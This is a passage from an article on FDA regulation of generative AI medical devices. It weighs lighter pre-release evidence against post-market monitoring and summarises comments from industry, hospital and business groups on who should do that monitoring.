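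Lenz points out that FDA guidance on higher-risk and novel devices already allows data collected after release to resolve some doubts about effectiveness, though in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. She also thinks that some of the monitoring ideas might need new legal powers. Whether FDA has those powers could determine whether it is safe to accept weaker evidence before release, since doing so makes sense only if the agency can quickly restrict or withdraw a product that performs badly.

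Accepting thinner evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward would be easiest to defend for products whose errors are found quickly and do little harm. Take software that drafts reports on old, healed rib fractures. A radiologist corrects each draft within minutes, so the number of corrections gives a quick measure of accuracy, and an error rarely harms anyone. Software that looks for a rare, fatal condition has neither advantage. Before release in both cases, FDA would need to set the minimum performance and a deadline for reaching it, much as a change control plan sets limits before the maker retrains the model.

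### The comments on FDA's paper

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies all sent comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). There appears to be no published count of how many of the 500-odd responses favoured accepting more uncertainty before release.

Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible for monitoring. If FDA sided with the hospital and doctor groups in Vaidya's article, makers would be responsible and couldn't simply hand the work to their customers. That fits FDA's suggestion that makers take the lead, but makers would still need hospitals to supply scans and final diagnoses.

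Business groups worry more about rigid rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using FDA's risk grid to decide how much evidence and monitoring a product needs, but not as a new device classification. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems, fears that a small difference in how FDA describes a product could greatly change its regulatory burden. It also wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs instead of broad tests of "competency", and asks FDA for examples of when a silent trial would be enough.

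Responses to an earlier FDA request about measuring AI performance in real use showed the same division. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, told FDA there is "no one-size-fits all approach" to monitoring and that existing quality rules already provide strong tools. The American Hospital Association wanted FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and address the shortage of money and equipment for monitoring, according to 24x7. Makers and hospitals both prefer monitoring that varies with risk, but each has reasons to want the other to pay for it.
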